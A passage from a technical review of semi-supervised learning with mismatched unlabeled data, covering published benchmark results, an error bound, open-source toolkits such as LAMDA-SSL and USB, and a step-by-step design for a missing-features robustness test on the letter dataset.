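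The results fit this explanation. FreeMatch had a lower average than the baseline in 11 of the 12 feature and distribution tests with 1,000 or 2,000 steps, and a higher average in three of the four tests with at least 5,000 steps. The explanation remains a guess because nobody has tested it by training for longer.

The CIFAR-10 results also come from models that were far less accurate than usual. FixMatch reached 55.1% with 200 labels and matching data, while its inventors reported 94.93% with 250 labels. *C-Score* reports 71.3% with 40 labels, using a different network and a learning rate 60 times as high. A less accurate model produces more wrong pseudo-labels, so the fragility of FixMatch and its successors may be partly due to how they were trained here.

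### Methods designed for mismatched data

The evidence is stronger that methods designed for mismatched data aren't reliably more robust. Jia and colleagues tested four such methods, two of which build on ordinary SSL methods that they also tested alone. They added Fix-A-Step to FixMatch, with the same settings, and CAFA to Pi-Model, so comparing each pair shows what the addition achieved.

Fix-A-Step builds on FixMatch and CAFA builds on Pi-Model, but neither consistently improved on its base method. Across the 14 feature and distribution tests on tables and images, Fix-A-Step had a higher average accuracy than FixMatch in six, and CAFA had a higher average accuracy than Pi-Model in five. Fix-A-Step's published expected gap is 6.2 points, close to FixMatch's 6.5, and CAFA's is 1.0, close to Pi-Model's 1.2. Choosing between Fix-A-Step and CAFA is therefore largely a choice of base method.

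CAFA's result is more surprising because the method includes a step for reducing distribution mismatch. It beat Pi-Model in only four of the nine distribution tests. On the wine dataset, it averaged 87.6%, compared with 96.1% for Pi-Model and 87.5% for the baseline. Reducing this mismatch is probably difficult when the table has about 18 unlabeled rows.

UASD's accuracy barely changed with the unlabeled data in most tests, while MTCF's fell 34 points on letter under distribution mismatch. Both methods focus on detecting examples from unseen classes, which doesn't help when every example belongs to a known class. None of the four methods had its settings tuned for these tests, and tuning might improve all of them.

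### Statistical methods on tables

Statistical methods should do well on tables, partly because consistency regularization is hard to apply to tabular data. Guo and colleagues point out that it needs altered copies of each example that keep the same class. Shifting a photograph slightly keeps its class, but tables have no equivalent change. Jia and colleagues instead added random noise to the rows, which, when the rows describe letters, can turn one letter's measurements into another's.

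However, the clearest evidence that statistical methods are better is probably a result of the copying error noted earlier. The error gave all six statistical methods and their supervised baseline, XGBoost, the same letter results under feature mismatch, which used 26 letters, as under label mismatch, which used 13.

The numbers fit the label test better than the feature test. XGBoost's accuracy is listed as 69.4% in both, but it is only 64.3% in the distribution test, which also has 26 letters and uses typical rows that should be easier to classify. FT-Transformer scored 66.0% in the distribution test, 49.0% in the feature test and 62.8% in the label test. It would be odd for XGBoost to gain 5 points between the distribution test and the harder feature test while FT-Transformer lost 17. If the numbers do belong to the label test, the statistical methods' results on the letter dataset with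 missing features are unpublished.

This is the only test of feature or distribution mismatch in which the best statistical method beat the best deep method. The table shows accuracy averaged over all mismatch levels.

| Test | Best statistical method, % | Best deep method, % |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, distribution | Assemble, 64.4 | Virtual adversarial training, 70.2 |
| Iris, distribution | Label Propagation, 97.8 | CAFA, 98.9 |
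| Wine, distribution | Tri-Training, 95.2 | Virtual adversarial training, 97.2 |
| Letter, feature | Tri-Training, 69.6 (probably copied) | UASD, 55.2 |
| Iris, feature | Assemble, 91.7 | SoftMatch, 93.4 |
| Wine, feature | Tri-Training, 92.4 | UASD, 96.2 |

Comparing the best of 14 deep methods with the best of six statistical ones favors the deep methods, particularly on iris and wine, where the test sets are tiny. The distribution test on letter is more convincing, with a median accuracy of about 67% for the deep methods and 61% for the statistical ones. Under label mismatch, though, Tri-Training beat every deep method on letter, with 69.6% accuracy against 64.9% for the best deep method, so the conclusion may hold there if the duplicated numbers belong to that test.

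Some of the wine results are doubtful too. At $t = 0$, XGBoost and each of the six statistical methods have the same accuracy in the feature test as in the label test, although the feature test has three grape varieties and the label test has two. Seven exact matches between different tasks are unlikely to be a coincidence.

The claim that statistical methods are more robust also depends on an unfair comparison. The published averages for the statistical methods come from tabular datasets, while those for the deep methods appear to come only from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the five feature and distribution tests on tabular data, excluding the suspect one, the average expected gap was 4.3 points for the statistical methods and 2.0 for the deep methods. Leaving out SSGMM, the least robust statistical method, lowers the statistical average only to 3.2 points.

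### What the error bound predicts

Jia and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error of an SSL model, which holds with a chosen probability. It involves two models: $h$, which assigns the pseudo-labels, and $f$, which trains on them and is the model that people use. With its variance terms collected into $V$, the limit on $f$'s error is

$$(1-\beta)\,\hat{E}_L(f) + \beta\,\hat{E}_U(f) + \beta\,\hat{E}_L(h) + V + \beta\,\theta\,(D_f + D_h)$$

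where $\beta$ is the fraction of the training data that is unlabeled, and $\theta$ is the fraction of the unlabeled data that is mismatched, both after any selection or weighting. The formula adds up three sources of error:

- **Learner bias** is how badly the models fit their training data. $\hat{E}_L$ is the error on the labeled examples, and $\hat{E}_U(f)$ is how often $f$ disagrees with the pseudo-labels.
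- **Sampling variance**, $V$, allows for the chance that the training examples are unrepresentative. It shrinks with more data and grows with more flexible models.
- **Mismatch** enters through $D_f$ and $D_h$, each the sum of the label, feature and distribution terms described earlier. It counts twice because mismatched data can mislead both models.

The limit rises with mismatch, but the formula also shows a drawback to filtering. For example, discarding black-and-white photographs of foxes and wolves lowers $\theta$ but raises $V$, because fewer unlabeled photographs remain.

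Mismatch can raise the limit on the error without raising the error itself, which could stay at 20% while the limit rises from 40% to 60%. The mismatch terms also don't distinguish helpful differences from harmful ones, because they use absolute values. Suppose a model gets 25% of film reviews wrong but only 10% of product reviews, because people write more bluntly about products. The distribution term is 15 percentage points, the same as if the model got 40% of product reviews wrong, even though its pseudo-labels are more accurate for product reviews than for film reviews.

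The bound is also too loose to be useful in practice. With 200 labels, ten classes and a 5% chance of failure, the part of $V$ that depends on the labels exceeds 100% for all but the simplest models, and the CIFAR experiments used ResNet50, which has more than 20 million parameters. Since no error rate can be above 100%, the bound doesn't rule out any result.

By comparison, the error bound for a supervised model is its training error plus a variance term for the labeled data. In SSL, $h$ also learns from the labeled data alone, so most of that variance term remains, and the unlabeled data add more. If all the models are of the same type and fit their training data perfectly, the SSL bound is always higher than the supervised one, even with no mismatch. Yet all 14 SSL methods beat the baseline on CIFAR-10 with matching data. The theorem identifies ways in which mismatch can cause errors,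 but it can't be used to predict whether a particular unlabeled set will cause them. Guo and colleagues, who include three of the four people behind the theorem, still list this as an open question in their review.

### Evidence from other studies

No other group appears to have repeated these tests, and the results for missing features come only from this paper. Recent studies that plot accuracy against contamination, such as *USE* and *C-Score*, follow the RE-SSL design from *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* and don't use the RAC or its six measures. They can therefore confirm the conclusions about distribution mismatch only indirectly.

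Like the AG News results, the text experiments in *USE* indicate that methods with thresholds can be robust. The task was to predict star ratings for Yelp reviews. Adding film reviews from IMDB comes close to a distribution mismatch, because a film review could also have a star rating. Averaged over contamination levels from 0% to 80%, accuracy was 61.9% for FixMatch, 62.1% for FlexMatch and 61.8% for UDA, all about 2 points above the baseline. Adding news stories, which have no star ratings, gave nearly the same averages. The matching Yelp reviews stayed in the training data throughout, which makes this test easier than one that replaces them.

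The image experiments in *C-Score* show the opposite. Adding 50,000 STL-10 images to 50,000 matching ones lowered FlexMatch from 79.2% to 68.4% on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. The paper treats STL-10 as foreign data, but nine of its ten labeled classes are also in CIFAR-10, so much of the mismatch may be one of distribution. (STL-10's large unlabeled set also includes other animals and vehicles.)

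Wrong pseudo-labels for the added images may not be the main reason for this fall. FlexMatch accepted the STL-10 images less than 3% as often as matching ones. It also lost almost as much accuracy when the added images were house numbers, which look nothing like STL-10. Both experiments halved the number of matching images in each training batch, which could explain part of the loss.

Liang and colleagues found that distribution mismatch was much more harmful than it appeared in the Image-CLEF results. When the labeled and unlabeled images of office and household objects had different styles, most SSL methods did significantly worse than the supervised model. They suggest that a change of style leads to more wrong pseudo-labels than corruptions such as blur. In their corruption experiments, performance fell further as the share of corrupted images grew and when labels were scarce. It fell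 most on the kind of image found in the unlabeled data, and performance on those images matters for domain adaptation but not for robust SSL.

The tests by Jia and colleagues don't deliberately vary how common each class is. Pham, Herrmann and Zabih (2025) study this kind of distribution mismatch in *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation*. They explain that ordinary pseudo-labeling is biased toward the class frequencies of the labeled data. For example, if half of the labeled photographs show wolves but only a tenth of the unlabeled ones do, the model will label too many animals as wolves. Pham and colleagues first estimate the class frequencies in the unlabeled data, then use that estimate to correct the pseudo-labels. This improved the performance of common pseudo-labeling methods, which suggests that some of the harm from distribution mismatch is avoidable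 when the difference is simple enough to estimate.

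## Open-source toolkits and how to run an evaluation with them

Two implementations of the same SSL method can give different accuracies. A paper usually defines a method by its loss, but an implementation also includes a network, data augmentation, a learning rate schedule and a number of training steps. If a researcher tests two methods in separate codebases, a difference in any of these can be mistaken for a difference in robustness.

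Two toolkits show how much the code matters even when the labeled and unlabeled data match. Jia and colleagues used *LAMDA-SSL* for their experiments, while TorchSSL is an older toolkit from the developers of FlexMatch. The developers of both toolkits published accuracies for CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. The TorchSSL numbers come from a copy of its README in *TorchSSL/TorchSSL*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software.

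| Method | LAMDA-SSL, % | TorchSSL, % |
|---|---|---|
| ReMixMatch | 96.2 | 95.2 |
| UDA | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| FlexMatch | 95.4 | 95.8 |
| FixMatch | 95.3 | 95.8 |
| MixMatch | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| Mean Teacher | 92.0 | 91.9 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 88.2 | 89.5 |
| Pi-Model | 87.1 | 86.9 |
| Pseudo Label | 85.9 | 84.9 |

The two toolkits differ by about half a point on average and by 1.3 points at most, which is enough to move ReMixMatch from first place in LAMDA-SSL to fourth in TorchSSL. Results can differ far more with fewer labels. With 40 labels, FixMatch reached 92.5% in TorchSSL but only 71.3% in the *C-Score* experiments.

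Differences like these could easily affect a robustness curve. For example, one toolkit's image distortions might include fading the colors, while another's only shift and rotate the image. A model trained with the first toolkit is trained on nearly gray photographs, so it will probably give better pseudo-labels to gray ones. If a researcher ran FixMatch in the first toolkit and SoftMatch in the second, FixMatch might look more robust to missing color only because of the distortions.

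The same code can give different results on another computer. Oliver and colleagues warn in the notes to their 2018 code (copied in Ecosyste.ms' *realistic-ssl-evaluation*) that software versions and random seeds affect the results. They advise researchers to rerun the older methods alongside a new one rather than reuse the published numbers.

Shared code also has a drawback, which is that its mistakes can affect every study that uses it. *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* and Jia and colleagues both used LAMDA-SSL, and in both studies ICT's results hardly changed with the unlabeled data. Because the studies share a toolkit, these aren't two independent findings about ICT. The settings are a more likely reason for the flat curves than the code, which can work: *LAMDA-SSL* lists 92.6% accuracy for ICT on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. The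 toolkit's FixMatch example trains for $2^{20}$ (about a million) steps, while Jia and colleagues used only 1,000 or 2,000 in most of their tests.

### What LAMDA-SSL contains

LAMDA-SSL is a Python toolkit from Nanjing University. It includes 12 older statistical methods and 18 deep learning methods, all of which run with the same commands.

| | Methods |
|---|---|
| Statistical, for classification | SSGMM, TSVM, LapSVM, Label Propagation, Label Spreading, Co-Training, Tri-Training, SemiBoost, Assemble |
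| Statistical, for predicting numbers | CoReg |
| Statistical, for clustering | Constrained K-Means, Constrained Seed K-Means |
| Deep, based on consistency or pseudo-labels | Ladder Network, Pi-Model, Temporal Ensembling, Mean Teacher, virtual adversarial training, UDA, Pseudo Label, S4L, ICT, MixMatch, ReMixMatch, FixMatch, FlexMatch |
| Deep, based on generating examples | ImprovedGAN, SSVAE |
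| Deep, for graphs | SDNE, GCN, GAT |

The developers also adapted Pi-Model, Mean Teacher and ICT to predict numbers instead of classes.

The commands follow scikit-learn, the most widely used Python library for statistical machine learning. Every method has a `fit` function for training and a `predict` function for classifying new examples. The only change from scikit-learn is that `fit` takes the unlabeled examples as a third input:

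```
model.fit(X=labeled_X, y=labeled_y, unlabeled_X=unlabeled_X)
predictions = model.predict(X=test_X)
```

The experimenter can therefore test robustness by passing any unlabeled set to `fit`, including one with missing features, without changing the method's code.

The deep methods run on PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, and can use graphics processors. *LAMDA-SSL* lets users replace one part of a deep method, such as the dataset, sampler, augmentation, network, optimizer or learning rate schedule, without changing the others. A fair comparison uses the same network, optimizer and schedule for every method. The toolkit also has 45 functions for preparing tables, images, text and graphs, and five hyperparameter search methods. Its 16 evaluation metrics, such as accuracy and F1, each describe one trained model rather than a curve.

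*LAMDA-SSL* was at version 1.0.2 on PyPI in May 2026. Its requirements are minimum versions, such as Python 3.7 and PyTorch 1.9, so a new installation may use much newer software than the developers tested. Published results should list the exact versions used.

### Where to find code for mismatched data

LAMDA-SSL's documentation doesn't describe any function for creating a mismatch. The paper that introduces the toolkit, *LAMDA-SSL*, mentions open environments only as a direction for future work. Jia and colleagues released their mismatched datasets and code separately, as Robust-SSL-Benchmark.

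Neither package documents all 20 methods used in the experiments. LAMDA-SSL lists the six statistical methods and eight of the 14 deep ones, omitting FreeMatch, SoftMatch, UASD, CAFA, MTCF and Fix-A-Step. Robust-SSL-Benchmark lists 13 methods, including FreeMatch, SoftMatch and Fix-A-Step, but not UASD, CAFA or MTCF. Anyone who wants to repeat the tests of methods designed for mismatched data should therefore check that code for those methods exists before planning the experiment.

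The RESSL repository is another place to look, because its developers tested all six of these methods, along with OpenMatch. rundohe provides scripts for five experiments, all with unseen classes:

- changing the number of unseen-class images
- changing the number of unseen classes
- changing which class is unseen
- taking the foreign images from MNIST instead of CIFAR
- making some unseen classes more common than others

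None of the scripts removes features or replaces images with ones of the same classes from another source. They would still be a useful template for a test that does either, because *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* drew a new training set with each of its three seeds.

### Other toolkits

TorchSSL has 11 SSL methods and five image datasets. Its developers stopped maintaining it in August 2022 and recommend its successor, USB. They still added FreeMatch and SoftMatch to TorchSSL in early 2023, and its last update was in August 2023. It is now mainly useful for reproducing older results.

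USB covers images, text and audio, and users can install it as a Python package called `semilearn`. A settings file specifies the method, the network and the number of training steps, so users can easily publish exactly what they ran. An example from PyTorch uses FreeMatch, a small pretrained Vision Transformer and 500 training steps. The README still gives the number of methods as 14, but its list of updates in Ecosyste.ms' *microsoft/Semi-supervised-learning* names six later additions, including FreeMatch and SoftMatch. The developers also added methods for data in which some classes are much more common than others.

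USB takes much less compute to run than TorchSSL because it uses pretrained networks, though pretraining can also hide a mismatch. Even so, testing FixMatch on all 15 tasks at six mismatch levels would take about 234 days on a single graphics processor, at 39 days per level.

The code from Oliver and colleagues is the oldest of these packages and includes a test with unseen classes. It has a settings file for every experiment in their paper and a script that records which images are labeled, so that other researchers can use the same split. Another script measures a model's accuracy on many small validation sets. In the example output, the same model's accuracy ranges from 86% to 94% across ten of these sets. The code uses TensorFlow and was last changed in July 2019, so getting it to run today would probably take some work.

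WILDS is the best starting point for natural mismatches. The package downloads the data, splits it into the standard sets, evaluates predictions and includes example training code. WILDS also has leaderboards with a separate track for methods that use unlabeled data, but they measure adaptation rather than robust SSL.

| | SSL methods | Data | Ready-made mismatch | License | Latest version or change | As of |
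|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA-SSL | 30 | Tables, images, text, graphs | None documented | MIT | Version 1.0.2 | May 2026 |
| RESSL | 15 in the paper | Images | Unseen classes | Not given in the README | No formal release | April 2026 |
| USB | 14, plus later additions | Images, text, audio | None with adjustable levels | MIT | Code changed in March 2025 | March 2025 |
| TorchSSL | 11 | Images | None with adjustable levels | MIT | Code changed in August 2023 | November 2024 |
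| Code of Oliver and colleagues | Those in the 2018 paper | Images | Unseen classes | Apache 2.0 | Code changed in July 2019 | February 2024 |
| WILDS | Those in the 2021 paper | Images, text, molecules | Natural differences between sources | MIT | Version 2.0.1 | May 2026 |

The *wilds* page on piwheels, a site that builds Python packages for small computers, lists version 2.0.0 from December 2021 as the newest release of WILDS, but the package's own instructions refer to version 2.0.1.

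LAMDA-SSL is the obvious choice for tabular data because the other toolkits don't support it. For images and text, USB has more of the recent methods and may be easier to keep running. The READMEs of LAMDA-SSL, USB, TorchSSL, RESSL and the 2018 code don't mention combining several kinds of mismatch or calculating confidence intervals for measures computed from a robustness curve. The code may include undocumented functions for these tasks, but experimenters should expect to write their own.

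### A test with missing features, step by step

The letter dataset suits a first test because it is small enough for one machine and has thousands of test rows. In the design below, every unlabeled row loses the same features, as if those measurements had never been taken. The mismatch levels $t = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8$ and $1$ correspond to removing 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 of the 16 features. Unlike the design Jia and colleagues used, this one keeps six features even at the highest level.

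1. Set aside 9,000 of the 20,000 rows for testing, and use the same ones throughout.
2. For each seed, draw five labeled rows per letter from the other 11,000 rows, which makes 130. Draw 10,000 more rows and hide their labels.
3. Scale every feature with the mean and standard deviation of the labeled rows. The labeled average of each feature is then 0.
4. Put the 16 features in a random order. To create each unlabeled set, replace the first 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 features in this order with 0.
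5. Train the supervised-only baseline on the labeled rows.
6. Train every SSL method on the same labeled rows with each of the six unlabeled sets.
7. Save the predictions for all test rows.

In pseudocode:

```
test = 9,000 rows, drawn once
for seed in 0, 1, 2:
    L = 5 labeled rows per letter, none of them in test
    U = 10,000 other rows, with labels hidden
    scale L, U and test with the means and deviations of L
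    order = the 16 features in random order

    baseline = train_supervised(L, seed)
    save(seed, "baseline", baseline.predict(test))

    for k in 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10:        # t = k / 10
        U_k = copy of U with features order[0:k] set to 0
        for method in methods:
            model = method(settings, seed)
            model.fit(X=L.X, y=L.y, unlabeled_X=U_k)
            save(seed, method, k / 10, model.predict(test))
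```

Scaling the data with the labeled rows keeps the scale the same at every level. Scaling it with the unlabeled rows would change the scale as features went missing, and part of the curve would reflect that change.

Each seed uses one random order for removing features, so the two features missing at $t = 0.2$ are also missing at every higher level. Three seeds cover only three orders, so it would help to add a second curve that removes the most relevant features first.

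In paired runs, models with the same seed should start with the same network weights. Creating the unlabeled set also uses random numbers, so the program should reset the random number generator just before it creates each model. Otherwise the weights may differ between levels.

The number of runs is

$$6 \text{ levels} \times 3 \text{ seeds} \times M \text{ methods} + 3 \text{ baseline runs}$$

This takes 93 runs for five methods and 255 for 14. The baseline needs only one run per seed because it doesn't use the unlabeled rows. It is also the reduced arm of the three-arm design.

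The same program works for gray photographs. The experimenter puts the unlabeled photographs, rather than the features, in a random order and turns the first fraction $t$ of them gray. This is a share design, so it also needs a reduced arm that contains only the remaining color photographs.

### Checks before the full experiment

A few test runs can reveal problems that would otherwise waste the whole experiment.

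The first step is to check that the unlabeled data have any effect. This takes two training runs per method with the same seed, one with complete unlabeled rows and one with all 16 features in those rows set to 0. If both runs give identical predictions for all 9,000 test rows, the method is probably not learning from the unlabeled rows, and its flat curve would not be evidence of robustness. This check would have caught the flat curves of ICT and Mean Teacher in the published tests on tabular data.

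The next step is to compare the baseline with an SSL method whose unlabeled loss has zero weight (`lambda_u=0` in LAMDA-SSL's FixMatch). The two models should have nearly the same accuracy. If the SSL method is 3 points better, its augmentation or training schedule is better than the baseline's, and the experimenter should give the baseline the same augmentation and schedule.

The experimenter also has to choose the number of training steps. At ten steps per second, a run with LAMDA-SSL's example setting of $2^{20}$ steps would take 29 hours, and 93 runs would take almost four months. A shorter schedule is fine if accuracy at $t = 0$ has leveled off by the end. The experimenter can check this with labeled validation rows, which count toward the label budget.

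The accuracy reported for each run should come from the model at the end of training. TorchSSL's published numbers are instead the best accuracy each run reached, which can hide a drop late in training.

### From saved predictions to a curve

Saving predictions as well as accuracies makes it possible to count the test rows that exactly one of two methods gets right. The predictions take little space, since 93 runs produce about 840,000 predicted letters.

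Suppose the baseline gets 58%, 60% and 56% with the three seeds. The table gives invented accuracies for one SSL method.

| Missing features | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0, % | 64 | 63 | 62 | 60 | 58 | 56 |
| Seed 1, % | 65 | 65 | 63 | 61 | 60 | 57 |
| Seed 2, % | 61 | 60 | 60 | 58 | 55 | 54 |
| Average, % | 63.3 | 62.7 | 61.7 | 59.7 | 57.7 | 55.7 |
| Average gain over the baseline, points | +5.3 | +4.7 | +3.7 | +1.7 | −0.3 | −2.3 |

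The area under the average curve is 60.2%, the worst-case accuracy is 55.7%, and the total change is 7.7 points. The plot should have the number of missing features on the horizontal axis and show the average curve, a thin line for each seed, and the baseline as a horizontal line at 58%. In this example, the average curve crosses the baseline between six and eight missing features.

The areas under the three seeds' gain curves are 2.6, 2.0 and 2.1 points. The average gain is 2.2, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 3.0, so this method clearly beats the baseline over the whole range of levels.

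Three seeds aren't enough to show that the method is unsafe, though. With ten missing features, the gains are −2, −3 and −2 points. The 95% interval for this level alone is −3.8 to −0.9, but adjusting for all six levels widens it to −6.0 to +1.3, which includes zero. With ten seeds and the same average and spread, the adjusted interval would be about −2.9 to −1.7, entirely below zero. That would take seven more runs each of the method and the baseline.
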